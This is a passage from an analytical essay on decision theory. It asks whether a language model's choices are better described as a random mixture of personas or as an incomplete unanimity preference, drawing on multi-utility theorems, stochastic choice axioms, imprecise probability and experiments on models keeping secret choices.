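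The proof is geometric. By independence, whether p ≿ q depends only on the direction of the difference between the two lotteries' probabilities. The directions that count as improvements form a cone, which is convex because of independence and closed because of continuity. Each utility function defines a flat surface through the tip of the cone, with the changes that raise expected utility on one side. U can be the set of utility functions whose surfaces have the whole cone on that side. Because the cone is closed and convex, it contains exactly the changes that lie on that side of all these surfaces.

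Personas that disagree about sure options can still agree about lotteries over them. The two charity personas disagree about whether the split grant is better than the clinic, and about whether it is better than the school. But a fair coin toss between the clinic and the school has an expected utility of 5 for each persona, and the split grant has a utility of 7, so both prefer the split grant to the toss. They both prefer it to any lottery that gives the clinic between 30% and 70% of the probability and the school the rest.

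At a 70% chance of the clinic, the lottery is worth 7 to persona 1, the same as the split grant, and 3 to persona 2. Under the theorem's definition, the split grant is strictly preferred because it is as good as the lottery for persona 1 and better for persona 2. The unanimity relation ranks neither option above the other, because it requires every persona to have a strict preference. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) shows that the 2004 representation typically has to include utilities that give two options equal value even when one is strictly preferred, unless it uses a set of utilities that is not compact. The two definitions agree on sure options, because the personas' rankings contain no ties.

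People can also share a utility function but disagree about probabilities. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues call a choice "objectively rational" when its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability distribution in a set. This definition requires unanimity across beliefs instead of tastes.

### Why averages can join the set

Economists usually take U to be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of its members. Adding these averages doesn't change the unanimous preference. If two utilities both rank p at least as high as q, any average of them does too, and if they disagree, both are still in U after the average is added.

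A blended persona is a single chooser whose utilities are the average of the personas' utilities, weighted by the persona weights. For the charity, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give it utilities of 6.1 for A⁺, 6 for A, 7 for C (the split grant) and 4 for B. It ranks the split grant first, which neither persona does. The unanimous preferences over lotteries stay the same if the blended persona, or every weighted average of the two personas, is added to the set.

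By the uniqueness part of the theorem, two sets of utilities represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same larger set. The larger set generated by U contains every function formed by multiplying utilities in U by non-negative numbers and adding the results and any constant, along with the limits of such functions. If U consists of one non-constant utility, this condition reduces to the familiar rule that the zero point and the unit of utility are arbitrary.

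In the charity example, someone who knew all the preferences over lotteries could recover the utilities of personas 1 and 2, apart from their zero points and units, because the two lie at the edges of the larger set. They could not recover the persona weights or tell whether there was a third persona between the two, because neither affects the preferences.

A chooser can respect every unanimous preference and also have others. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group and its members all have complete expected utility preferences, and the group respects the members' unanimous weak preferences, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The blended persona's utility is such a sum. Danan and colleagues extend the theorem to incomplete preferences and find that the group's preferences can lie anywhere between a complete weighted sum and the unanimity relation.

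Suppose a chooser averages the two personas' utilities but accepts any weight on persona 1 between 0.4 and 0.65. Every such average ranks the split grant above the other three options. Some rank the clinic above the school and others do the reverse, so the chooser still has no ranking between those two. The unanimity relation is therefore the most cautious way to respect the personas' agreements, and choosing it over the alternatives requires a further argument.

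### A set of utilities is not a set of agents

Dushnik and Miller's result and the theorem about lotteries both start from preferences and construct a set of rankings or utilities that would produce them. Neither proves that the chooser contains anything with those rankings or utilities.

Economists apply the same mathematics to quite different cases, so a set of two utilities could describe two people or one hesitant person. Manolo mentions both an individual who is sometimes indecisive and a decision maker made up of several agents, such as a coalition. Danan and colleagues add a third case, in which people have complete preferences but an observer can only partly identify them. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), each member of a group has their own set of utility functions and reserves judgment when those functions conflict.

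Given the personas and their rankings, the unanimity relation follows by definition. But a researcher who found that a language model's preferences were transitive and incomplete would not have shown that the model has personas. Evidence of personas has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments with persona prompts or measurements inside the model.

### A committee whose members all have a veto

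AI alignment researchers have discussed at length an argument that treats the rankings as belonging to subagents on a committee. Suppose an agent won't swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, or a pepperoni for a mushroom. If it preferred either pizza, it would accept one of the swaps, and if it were indifferent, it should be willing to make both, so no utility function over pizzas describes it. A trader still can't exploit it in the usual way, by leading it around a cycle of preferences and charging for each step, because its preferences have no cycle.

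Since these preferences form a partial order, we can describe the agent as a committee whose members have complete preferences and can each veto a change. For example, if one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever pizza it has. According to the argument, we can describe any consistent but incomplete preferences this way, so a committee can replace the single utility maximizer in most cases where people model a system as one.

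The argument's main real-world example is a financial market. Traders agree only to deals that leave them no worse off, but the market as a whole generally has no utility function, because its behavior depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. Two markets with the same total holdings and prices may therefore respond differently to the next offer. By the same argument, human behavior may resemble the choices of a committee, which would give some theoretical support to psychological accounts of competing inner parts.

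Critics reply that the preferences depend mostly on the veto and very little on the subagents. The same members produce quite different preferences under another voting rule, as the cycle of majorities shows. In 1953 David McGarvey proved that majority voting can produce any pattern of wins between pairs. For each pair in which x should beat y, he adds two voters who rank x above y and whose rankings are opposite on every other pair, so that their votes on those pairs cancel out. So if any voting rule is allowed, the claim that a system consists of subagents rules out almost no preferences between pairs. The claim is informative only about how the system works inside, and incomplete preferences are weak evidence that the system contains subagents.

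Defenders accept that the unanimity rule matters more than the members, but reply that evolution or training might still favor real subagents, because a committee with vetoes stays free of wasteful cycles under most changes, while other designs would not. Testing this conjecture would mean looking for subagents inside trained networks or living things. The essay *Why Not Subagents?* raises a separate problem, that the members could do better by bargaining in advance.

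The veto is also the part of the argument that is doubtful for a language model. If each run draws one persona and that persona answers, the others cannot block the answer. The personas may still have a unanimity relation, but the model would not act as a committee.

### Choosing when the personas disagree

The pizza committee keeps what it has because the argument treats a missing preference as a reason to keep the current option. That rule isn't part of the unanimity relation, which excludes an option only when every persona prefers the same other option on the menu. The remaining options are called undominated. From {A⁺, A, B} the relation excludes A and leaves A⁺ and B, and from {A, B} it excludes nothing. To predict an answer to the second question, we need to add a rule for missing preferences.

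| Rule | Prediction for A against B over many runs |
|---|---|
| Keep the default | A every time if the clinic grant is already in place, and B every time if the school grant is. No prediction if there is no default |
| Defer | Neither grant. The model declines to choose or asks for guidance. No prediction if it has to choose |
| Pick arbitrarily | The same grant every time, as long as the basis for picking stays the same |
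| Randomise | A in some runs and B in others |

Keeping the default makes the choice depend on which grant is already in place. With the clinic grant in place, the model would accept A⁺ as a replacement but refuse B. With the school grant in place, it would refuse both A and A⁺. If the prompt mentions no existing grant, there is no default to keep, although a model might treat the first option it reads as the default.

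Deferring makes more sense when there is a gap than when there is a tie, since an indifferent chooser loses nothing by taking either option. Gerasimou (2021) studied how to tell indifference from indecisiveness in people's choices and found that choice models can describe those choices more accurately if they allow for both. A language model can defer only if the prompt allows it. If the prompt requires a one-word answer, as in many tests of model preferences, a second rule has to determine the choice.

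An arbitrary pick can follow a fixed rule. A model might always take the first option listed, in which case it would choose whichever of the clinic and the school came first, in every run. Evren describes a more deliberate version, in which a chooser first finds the undominated options and then applies a secondary criterion. For the charity, this might be administrative cost. The choices would look like a firm preference for one grant, and an observer would need to vary the criterion to discover the gap in the preference.

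Randomising is the only one of these rules that produces different answers when nothing about the question changes. In Ok and Tserenjigmid's version, an option has a positive probability of being chosen exactly when it is undominated. The definition doesn't otherwise restrict the probabilities, so it treats a 60/40 split and a 99/1 split alike. They warn that this makes it a crude test, since a person who chooses one option 99% of the time more plausibly prefers it and occasionally makes a mistake.

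*Randomization vs. Selection* gives a reason to avoid this rule. It shows that a chooser who systematically randomises between options it can't compare may lose money over a chain of decisions, and that deliberately selecting one of the options avoids the loss. Randomising between tied options costs nothing.

The charity example shows a different problem, which arises even in a single choice. If the random draw follows the persona weights, the model picks the clinic 60% of the time and the school 40% of the time, just as the mixture does. That lottery is worth 6 to persona 1 and 4 to persona 2, while the split grant is worth 7 to each, so both personas prefer the split grant.

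## Where do the two readings predict different choices?

The two readings are very hard to tell apart when a menu has only two options, because under both, the model always makes the same choice exactly when the personas agree. Their predictions differ on larger menus with an option like the split grant, which neither persona ranks first but no other option is better by both personas' rankings.

### Why pairs are not enough

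The sweetening test doesn't separate the two readings, because the clinic gets 60% of choices against the school with or without the bonus. The mixture predicts that share, while the unanimity relation is only consistent with it.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, explain a similar pattern with incomplete preferences. In their example, taken from the psychologist Amos Tversky, a New Yorker tosses a fair coin to choose between trips to Paris and Rome, and still does so when the Paris trip becomes a dollar cheaper.

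Two complete rankings explain the same choices equally well if the traveler uses each half the time, and one puts Paris above Rome at either price while the other puts it below. So a split that stays the same after sweetening doesn't prove a preferential gap.

Sometimes choosing Rome over discounted Paris rules out the single-ranking noise model. That model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so if discounted Paris always beats Paris, and Paris beats Rome half the time, then discounted Paris must always beat Rome.

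### The split grant on a menu of three

Now suppose the menu is {A, B, C}. Persona 1 prefers the clinic grant, A, to the split grant, C, and persona 2 prefers the school grant, B, to C. In the mixture, each run picks one persona's favorite, so it never picks C. But neither A nor B is better than C for both personas, so C is undominated, and a model that picks arbitrarily among undominated options may pick it. The blended persona always picks C, because the average utilities are 6 for A, 4 for B and 7 for C.

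A less attractive compromise helps to distinguish arbitrary picking from blending. Let D be a split grant whose high administrative costs reduce its utility to 4 for each persona. Both personas still rank it second, so nothing changes for the mixture or the unanimity relation. The blended persona now assigns a utility of 6 to A and 4 to both B and D, so it picks A.

| Menu | Random utility mixture | Random pick among undominated options | Blended persona |
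|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A 60%, B 40% | A in some runs, B in others | A always |
| {A⁺, B} | A⁺ 60%, B 40% | A⁺ in some runs, B in others | A⁺ always |
| {A, B, C} | A 60%, B 40%, C never | Each in some runs | C always |
| {A, B, D} | A 60%, B 40%, D never | Each in some runs | A always |

The random pick in the table gives every undominated option some chance of being chosen. Other rules for settling disagreements predict different choice probabilities, and drawing a persona according to the persona weights gives exactly the same probabilities as the mixture. The unanimity relation alone allows C to be chosen but doesn't require it.

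The blended persona's predictions depend on measuring the personas' utilities on a common scale. If we multiply all of persona 2's utilities by ten, its ranking stays the same, but the averages become 6 for A, 40 for B and 32.2 for C, and the blended persona picks the school. Averaging ranks instead of utilities avoids this problem but removes the compromise's advantage. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, A averages 1.2 points, C averages 1 and B averages 0.8.

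In 1989 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect, in which a moderate option becomes the most popular choice once the menu has a more extreme option on each side. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) examines rules that rank options by separate attributes, which play the role of personas here. It shows that a rule that picks only options ranked first on some attribute can't produce this effect, because the compromise option isn't first on any attribute.

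If a language model picked the split grant, this would refute the mixture of these two personas, but not every mixture, since a third persona might rank the split grant first. C beats A in only 40% of runs, so by regularity no mixture with fixed weights can give C more than 40% of choices from {A, B, C}. A larger share would rule out all such mixtures, while a smaller one would leave both readings possible.

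For example, a model that gives each undominated option an equal chance picks each of A, B and C a third of the time when offered all three, and each option half the time when offered any two. A mixture that puts equal weight on all six rankings of the three options produces the same choice probabilities.

A different menu can distinguish equal-chance picking from every mixture. Suppose the options are a grant to a northern clinic, a grant to a southern clinic and a grant to a school. Persona 1 ranks the school last, persona 2 ranks it first, and they disagree about which clinic is better. All three options are undominated, so equal-chance picking selects the school a third of the time. A fourth option is then added, a grant that funds both clinics. Both personas prefer it to either clinic alone, but persona 2 still ranks the school first. The single-clinic grants are now dominated, so the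 school's share rises to a half. Regularity rules out this increase for any mixture.

All these tests compare a model's choices before and after an option is added, and the extra text may affect the answer for other reasons. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a pre-registered experiment in which a model chose labels for short messages. Every kind of added option changed the odds between the original two. The top choice changed in 5–6% of items when the new option was unrelated or only similar to one of the originals, and in 15% when it was a near-copy. On contested items, the figures were 14–16% and 31%.

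Some of these shifts fit a mixture well. An option similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from the wrong answer, just as the clinic grant with a bonus takes runs only from the plain clinic grant. In a mixture, though, an option that no persona would pick should leave the other shares unchanged. A researcher who adds the split grant could also add an option that nobody would want, to measure how much a longer menu changes the answers by itself. Varying the order of the options would also help, since the size of the shift depended on the new option's position in the list.

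### When a mixture looks like an incomplete preference

We can ask more generally when random choices look as if they came from a single incomplete preference. In their 2022 paper, Ok and Tserenjigmid look for a transitive preference, possibly with gaps, such that the chooser sometimes picks an option from a menu exactly when it is undominated there. They prove that such a preference exists if and only if the choices satisfy two axioms:

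- **Stochastic Chernoff axiom.** If P(x, T) > 0, and S is a smaller menu that is part of T and contains x, then P(x, S) > 0.
- **Stochastic Condorcet axiom.** Let x be in S. If P(x, {x, y}) > 0 for every y in S with P(y, S) > 0, then P(x, S) > 0.

Under the Chernoff axiom, if the chooser sometimes picks an option from a menu, they also sometimes pick it from any smaller menu that contains it. This is a weak form of regularity, so every mixture satisfies it. Under the Condorcet axiom, the chooser sometimes picks an option x from menu S if, in pairwise choices, they sometimes pick x over each option that they sometimes pick from S.

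Choices based on an incomplete preference must satisfy the Condorcet axiom. Suppose the chooser never picks x from S. Then some option in S is preferred to x. If another option in S is preferred to that one, we move to it, and we repeat this until we reach an option y that no other option in S is preferred to. The chooser sometimes picks y from S, and by transitivity y is preferred to x. The chooser therefore never picks x when offered only x and y, so the condition in the axiom fails.

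A model that samples the two charity personas violates the Condorcet axiom. It picks C over A 40% of the time and C over B 60% of the time, but from {A, B, C} it sometimes picks A, sometimes B, and never C. No incomplete preference can explain these choices if every undominated option must have some chance of being picked.

For mixtures, Ok and Tserenjigmid turn the Condorcet axiom into a condition on the rankings. If u(x) is the position of x in a ranking, with higher numbers for better options, the condition is that for every menu S and every x in S,

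if minᵤ maxz [u(z) − u(x)] > 0, then maxz minᵤ [u(z) − u(x)] > 0

where u runs over the rankings in the mixture and z over the options in S. The left side says that every persona prefers something in S to x. The right side says that there is one option in S that every persona prefers to x. The split grant meets the "if" part, because persona 1 prefers the clinic and persona 2 prefers the school. It fails the "then" part because they don't prefer the same thing.

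The later paper by Ok and Tserenjigmid shows that, with two personas, this failure occurs exactly when the personas rank some three options in opposite orders. The middle option is then undominated but neither persona's favorite. Otherwise, on every menu, the mixture and the unanimity relation agree on which options can win.

More personas can remove the conflict. The three rankings that produced a cycle of majorities, a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b, satisfy the condition because each option is some persona's favorite. Their unanimity relation is empty, so on every menu each option is undominated, and each also has some chance of being chosen in the mixture. A researcher who looked only at which answers occur could not tell the two readings apart.

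Satisfying both axioms is also weak evidence that a model has several personas. The 2022 paper proves that choices made by adding random noise to one score per option always satisfy them, if the noise has a limited range and every combination of noise values is possible. The preference that explains these choices ranks x above y when x's score exceeds y's by more than the range of the noise. It leaves pairs with smaller gaps unranked, even though there is only one underlying ranking.

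Tversky's "elimination by aspects" also satisfies both axioms. In this procedure, a diner choosing a restaurant draws an attribute, such as "close to home", with a probability that depends on its importance, and drops every restaurant that lacks it. The diner repeats this with other attributes until one restaurant is left or the remaining ones all have the same attributes. The resulting preference ranks restaurant A above restaurant B when A has all of B's attributes and at least one more.

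A single preference may still explain choices that fail the Condorcet axiom. The charity choices also fit what Ok and Tserenjigmid call experimentation, in which a chooser has a complete preference, usually picks the best option, and occasionally tries others. Here the chooser would rank the clinic first and be indifferent between the split grant and the school.

### Favorites and undominated options in decision theory

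The split grant has a close counterpart in the theory of imprecise probability, which studies people who can't give an exact probability for an uncertain event and use a set of probabilities instead. The theory has two well-known rules for which options a person may choose:

- **Maximality** allows an option unless some other option has higher expected utility under every probability in the set.
- **E-admissibility** allows an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set.

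If we replace the probabilities with personas, the maximal options are those that are undominated under the unanimity relation. The E-admissible options are those that some persona ranks first, which are the options a mixture can produce.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example with three gambles in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. The first pays 1 unit of utility if an event happens and nothing otherwise, the second pays 1 unit if the event doesn't happen and nothing otherwise, and the third pays 0.4 either way. The probability of the event can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. One of the first two gambles always has an expected utility of at least 0.5, so the third is never the best and is therefore not E-admissible. But each of the first two has an expected utility of only 0.25 at one end of the range, so neither is always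 better than the third, which is therefore maximal.

These payoffs are a tenth of the personas' utilities for A, B and D, the costly split grant. Schervish and colleagues also consider a rule that ranks each gamble by its lowest expected utility, which always picks the constant gamble. For the personas, this rule would pick D from {A, B, D}, because D is worth 4 to both personas, while A and B are each worth nothing to one of them.

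Troffaes (2018) explains in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that E-admissible options are always maximal, and that the two rules agree on every menu of two options. They can disagree on larger menus unless the menu includes lotteries over its options. In one of his examples, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. The menu includes an option that pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails, a second that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third that pays 2.35 either way. The third option is maximal but not E-admissible. Choosing the first with probability 20% and the second with probability 80% gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is better than 2.35. Troffaes concludes that perhaps we should not treat the third option as optimal.

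His argument applies to D but not to C. A fair coin toss between the clinic and the school is worth 5 to each persona, and both prefer it to D, so D is dominated once the menu includes the toss. C, the original split grant, is worth 7 and stays undominated. It is E-admissible only if we add weighted averages of the personas to the set. It is then the best option for every average that gives persona 1 between 30% and 70% of the weight.

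Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2023) propose a criterion between the two rules in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*. It lets the user decide how far a maximal option may depart from E-admissibility.

### When every answer has some probability

So far, "never" has meant a probability of exactly zero. Language models rarely give any answer that probability, because the last step of the calculation assigns a positive probability to every token. Some programs discard the least likely tokens before sampling, but the resulting zeros depend on the program's cutoff as well as on the model.

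If every option has some chance of being chosen from every menu, both of Ok and Tserenjigmid's axioms hold automatically. Passing the test is then no evidence about the model, and the test can only recover a preference that ranks no option above any other. Strict unanimity has the same problem because it is sensitive to rare personas. If we attribute every stray answer to a persona with an unusual ranking, the unanimity relation is empty.

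One response is to treat some of these answers as noise. Chawla and colleagues noticed that models often refuse to choose between two options, especially in difficult ethical cases, and may state that they are picking at random. They therefore give each ordering in their statistical model a probability α of making a fair random choice instead of following its scores. The probability of picking i over j becomes

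α/2 + (1 − α) × (the Bradley–Terry probability)

If α is 0.1, the share of choices that go to the better option can never exceed 95%, even when that option is far better. An observer who required 100% agreement would therefore find no preferences, although the underlying scores might clearly favor one option. Fitting α separates random picking from disagreement between orderings only under assumptions about the form of the noise. The experiments also offered only pairs of options, so they could not include a split-grant test.

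Sampling creates the opposite problem because it can miss rare answers. If a model never picks A over A⁺ in 100 runs, the true probability of that choice could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a probability of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs in which the model never makes that choice. A unanimity relation based on observed answers can therefore lose preferences as the researcher collects more data.

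### Thresholds and transitivity

The obvious remedy is to say that the model prefers x to y if it picks x over y in at least, say, 95% of runs instead of all of them. This thresholded unanimity is easy to measure, but it may not be transitive.

Suppose each run draws one complete ranking, with a above b in 95% of runs and b above c in 95%. At most 5% of runs have b above a, and at most 5% have c above b. In all the others, at least 90% of runs, a is above b and b is above c, so a is above c. No better guarantee is possible, as these weights show:

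- 90% on a ≻ b ≻ c
- 5% on b ≻ c ≻ a
- 5% on c ≻ a ≻ b

A model can choose a over b in 95% of runs and b over c in 95%, but a over c in only 90%. By the 95% standard, it prefers a to b and b to c but has no preference between a and c. If the threshold is t, two such preferences guarantee only that the model chooses a over c in at least 2t − 1 of runs, and a chain of k preferences guarantees only that it chooses the first option over the last in at least 1 − k(1 − t).

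With enough options, the thresholded preferences can form a cycle. For example, 20 options in a fixed order give 20 rankings, each starting at a different option and wrapping around at the end. If each ranking has a weight of 5%, every option beats the next one in 95% of runs, and the last option beats the first equally often. At a 90% threshold, ten options are enough for a cycle. This can't happen under the single-ranking noise model, because of strong stochastic transitivity: if a beats b and b beats c in most runs, then a beats c at least as often as a beats b.

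We can keep transitivity by removing rare personas before checking for unanimity, instead of applying the threshold to each pair. Unanimity among the remaining personas is always transitive, but the result depends on which personas we remove. If we can discard only 5% of the weight in the three-ranking example, removing b ≻ c ≻ a leaves only a preference for a over b, while removing c ≻ a ≻ b leaves only a preference for b over c. We also have to identify the personas first, which may not be possible from choices alone.

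Ok and Tserenjigmid use a relative threshold, based on an idea Fishburn published in 1978. An option counts as acceptable on a menu if its probability is at least λ times that of the most popular option on the same menu. They check whether the acceptable options are the undominated ones under some transitive preference. Because thresholds can break transitivity, this takes three axioms instead of two: threshold versions of the Chernoff and Condorcet axioms, and a separate transitivity axiom.

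In the charity example, B is two thirds as popular as A on the full menu. For any λ up to 2/3, the choices still fail, since C is acceptable in both pairs but not on the full menu. For λ above 2/3, only the most popular option on each menu is acceptable, which is A whenever A is available and C when the menu is {B, C}. The choices then pass, but only because the threshold has removed persona 2 and left persona 1's ranking.

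A mixture can pass at one threshold and fail at another. Ok and Tserenjigmid give an example with weight 2/3 on x ≻ y ≻ z, 1/6 on y ≻ x ≻ z and 1/6 on z ≻ x ≻ y. When only x and y are available, x is chosen five times as often as y, but on the full menu it is chosen only four times as often. If the threshold λ is 0.22, y is therefore unacceptable against x alone but acceptable when z is added. The mixture fails for λ above 0.2 and up to 0.25, and passes at every other threshold. Because of such cases, they check all thresholds and don't recommend a single one.

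Ok and Tserenjigmid use the range of failures to measure how rational an individual's random choices are. An equal mixture of two opposed personas fails at every threshold, so it gets the lowest possible score. They think this is right, and compare such a chooser to a politician who argues as a firm Republican or a committed socialist depending on a coin toss. They add that this criticism of such a chooser doesn't apply when the rankings belong to different people. For a language model, the strength of the criticism therefore depends on whether we regard separate runs as one chooser or as many.

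In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show how thresholds affect real data. They gave five models pairs of short stories, each about a violation of a different moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. They read the choice probabilities from each model's first token, which avoids repeated sampling but captures the answer before any written reasoning. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, which differed in the severity of the violations and the order of the stories.

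In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the principles. Only 8 sets fitted a single ranking with at least 90% agreement on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of rankings fitted 13 sets. The 90% test is stricter than thresholded unanimity, which can leave some pairs unranked, so a set that failed the test might still contain many clear preferences.

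When each model's probabilities were averaged over its 12 sets, a mixture of rankings fitted four of the five models, including Gemini, for which it had fitted none of the separate sets. No model reached 90% agreement on every pair after averaging. Averaging can make a mixture fit even when it fits none of the separate sets. Suppose a model picks a over b, b over c and c over a, each with probability 75% when the options come in one order and 25% when they come in the other. Each set of answers violates the triangle inequality, but the averages are all 50%, which a mixture can produce. A researcher who pools different prompts may therefore find support for the mixture and lose evidence of unanimity, even if neither result holds for the model's answers to any single prompt.

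### Changing the persona weights

The two readings also differ if a new prompt or more training makes one persona more likely without making any other impossible. The mixture changes whenever the weights do, but the strict unanimity relation stays the same as long as the same personas remain possible. Ok and Tserenjigmid's condition for mixtures is also unaffected, because it depends only on which rankings have positive weight, not on how large the weights are.

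| Weight of persona 1 | Mixture: share of A against B | Strict unanimity on A and B | 95% agreement on A and B | Blended persona's choice from {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | No preference | No preference | C |
| 0.8 | 80% | No preference | No preference | A |
| 0.96 | 96% | No preference | A ≻ B | A |
| 1 | 100% | A ≻ B | A ≻ B | A |

Suppose a change to the prompt raises persona 1's weight from 0.6 to 0.8. The clinic's share rises by 20 percentage points, and the blended persona switches from the split grant to the clinic. On the unanimity reading, the model's preferences have not changed, only the way it settles disagreements has. Forecasting the next answer requires the weights, but the unanimity relation may be more useful for identifying which preferences would survive a change of prompt.

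Thresholds partly remove this stability. At a weight of 0.96, the 95% standard turns a gap between the clinic and the school into a preference, even though persona 2 still exists and prefers the school. An observer who sees this preference appear can't tell from the pair alone whether persona 2 has become rare or has disappeared.

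## When is a persona drawn, and how long does it last?

In a random utility mixture, each run draws one persona, and that persona answers. A language model instead produces one token at a time, with no separate step for picking a persona, and each token can make some personas more plausible and others less. How well the mixture describes a model therefore depends on how the persona weights change during a run and how much of that change carries over to the next run.

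### One token at a time

Suppose that a model predicts text exactly as a mixture of personas would produce it. Its probability for the next token is then an average over the personas:

P(next token | text so far) = Σₖ P(k | text so far) · P(next token | text so far, k)

The weights in this average follow Bayes' rule. We take the weight wₖ that the prompt gives persona k, multiply it by the probability that persona k would have written the answer up to this point, and rescale so that the weights add up to 1:

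P(k | text so far) = wₖ · P(answer so far | k) / Σⱼ wⱼ · P(answer so far | j)

In the charity example, the weights start at 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose persona 1, who wants the clinic, opens with the word "Health" 30% of the time, and persona 2, who wants the school, does so 5% of the time.

| | Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the first word | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Probability of opening with "Health" | 0.3 | 0.05 | |
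| Product | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Weight after "Health" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

In the 20% of runs that open with "Health", the model then chooses the clinic 90% of the time. In the other 80%, persona 1's weight falls to 0.525. The clinic's overall share is still 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.525 = 0.6. An opening that both personas use equally often, such as "I would", doesn't change the weights. Once the model has recommended the clinic, which persona 2 never does, persona 1's weight is 1.

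When we multiply the token probabilities to get the probability of a whole answer, the intermediate weights cancel and leave Σₖ wₖ · P(answer | k). This is the same probability we would get if each run drew a persona before the first word and let it write everything. We therefore can't tell from finished answers whether a persona was there from the start or emerged as the text grew.

*Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Song et al., 2026) derives these formulas for training data that mix several ways of solving a problem. It presents the formulas as a property of the distribution an ideal model would learn, and makes no claim about the model's internal circuits. According to *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak et al., 2026), the formulas hold exactly for a model that has learned perfectly, from unlimited data, to predict sequences whose hidden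 source was drawn at random. A real model only approximates this. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) applies the same idea to human dialogue. The training text doesn't record who is speaking or in what state of mind, so a good prediction has to average over the people who might be speaking.

### Fresh runs and long contexts

Within a run, all the text written so far stays in the context and keeps narrowing which personas are plausible. A new run starts from the prompt, so the weights return to 0.6 and 0.4.

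Li and colleagues' experiments show both effects in a controlled setting. They trained a small open model on 20,000 puzzles, each with two worked solutions. One solution used breadth-first search, which tries all the nearest moves before going further, and the other used depth-first search, which follows one line as far as it goes. The prompt didn't tell the model which to use. In eight fresh samples per puzzle, the model produced a correct solution of each kind for 94.5% of the test puzzles. In a second set of experiments, larger models trained on more data used the two methods in close to the 50/50 proportion they were trained on, and almost never switched in the middle of a solution. A random utility mixture should behave this way, with a new draw for each run and one method throughout. Chat models need not behave as neatly, because two personas may write alike for pages, whereas a single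 move can rule out one of the two search methods.

According to Kang and colleagues, a few demographic traits fit many different people, so if two independent runs start from the same traits and each adds new ones, the additions will probably conflict. They don't regard this as an error, because each run has continued with a different person who fits the description. To keep a new trait, the user has to add it to the context of later questions. A long life story in the prompt can hold the model to roughly one person.

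A persona's weight can rise quite suddenly as evidence for it accumulates. Suppose a persona starts with a weight of 1%, and is three times as likely as the alternative to produce each example in the prompt. Its weight is 8% after two examples, 45% after four and 88% after six. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports S-shaped curves of this kind in experiments that used examples to change a model's persona.

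A researcher who asks a model a hundred questions in one conversation therefore doesn't get a hundred independent draws. Separate runs are the right data for estimating persona weights. A shared context can instead help show which tastes go together. As in Fishburn's example, this can require two answers from the same persona, and a single run can supply them only if the first answer shifts the weights for the second.

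### Secrets that the model never chose

In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues used the game of twenty questions to argue that a dialogue system doesn't commit to a character in advance. The user asks the system to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes/no questions. If the user gives up, the system names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the system sometimes names a different object that also fits, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues compared the secret object to the character that the system plays. Researchers have since tested the point in several ways.

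In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models ten numbers and told them to pick one secretly. After each yes/no question, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had picked. They set the temperature to zero where they could, so that random sampling would not explain changes in the answer. GPT-4o's reported number changed on 43% of turns on average, and at least once in every dialogue. Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in the model's internal goal. Extra training that penalized changes in the reported number cut a smaller model's rate from 37% to 14%.

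Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, offers a simpler explanation: there was no goal to drift. A model's state depends only on the tokens it has processed. So if the model has replied "DONE" to the instruction in every run, all runs are in the same state, and none can contain a secret the others lack. Later questions add new tokens, which can change the answer the model favors.

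His experiments with two recent open models support this. When he told them to choose secretly among ten options, their later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt stated the secret choice, they gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability. When he let a model sample a choice and left that choice in the conversation, about 99% of the continuations followed it. So these models could reliably keep a choice once it was in the text.

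Shkolnikov's argument rules out a secret that differs between runs, but every run could still favor the same number. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found a strong bias towards 7. They asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, 2, and so on. If a model had settled on a number and answered honestly, its shares of "yes" across the ten numbers should add up to 1. For seven of the models they added up to 0, because those models answered "no" every time.

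A mixture that drew a new number for each question would also pass this test, since the weights on the ten numbers add up to 1. The models that failed therefore don't fit a fixed set of weights on honest characters who each have a number in mind. This is evidence against the mixture, at least for questions that ask about one option at a time. It also means that "Would you fund the clinic?" and "Would you fund the clinic or the school?" may not measure the same weights.

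Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that, in general, a model that hosts the game and sees only the public conversation can't guarantee to stay faithful to a fixed word while also leaving the word open. If two words both fit the conversation so far, some guess would require a different reply for each. The model has only one probability distribution over replies, so it can't be right for both words.

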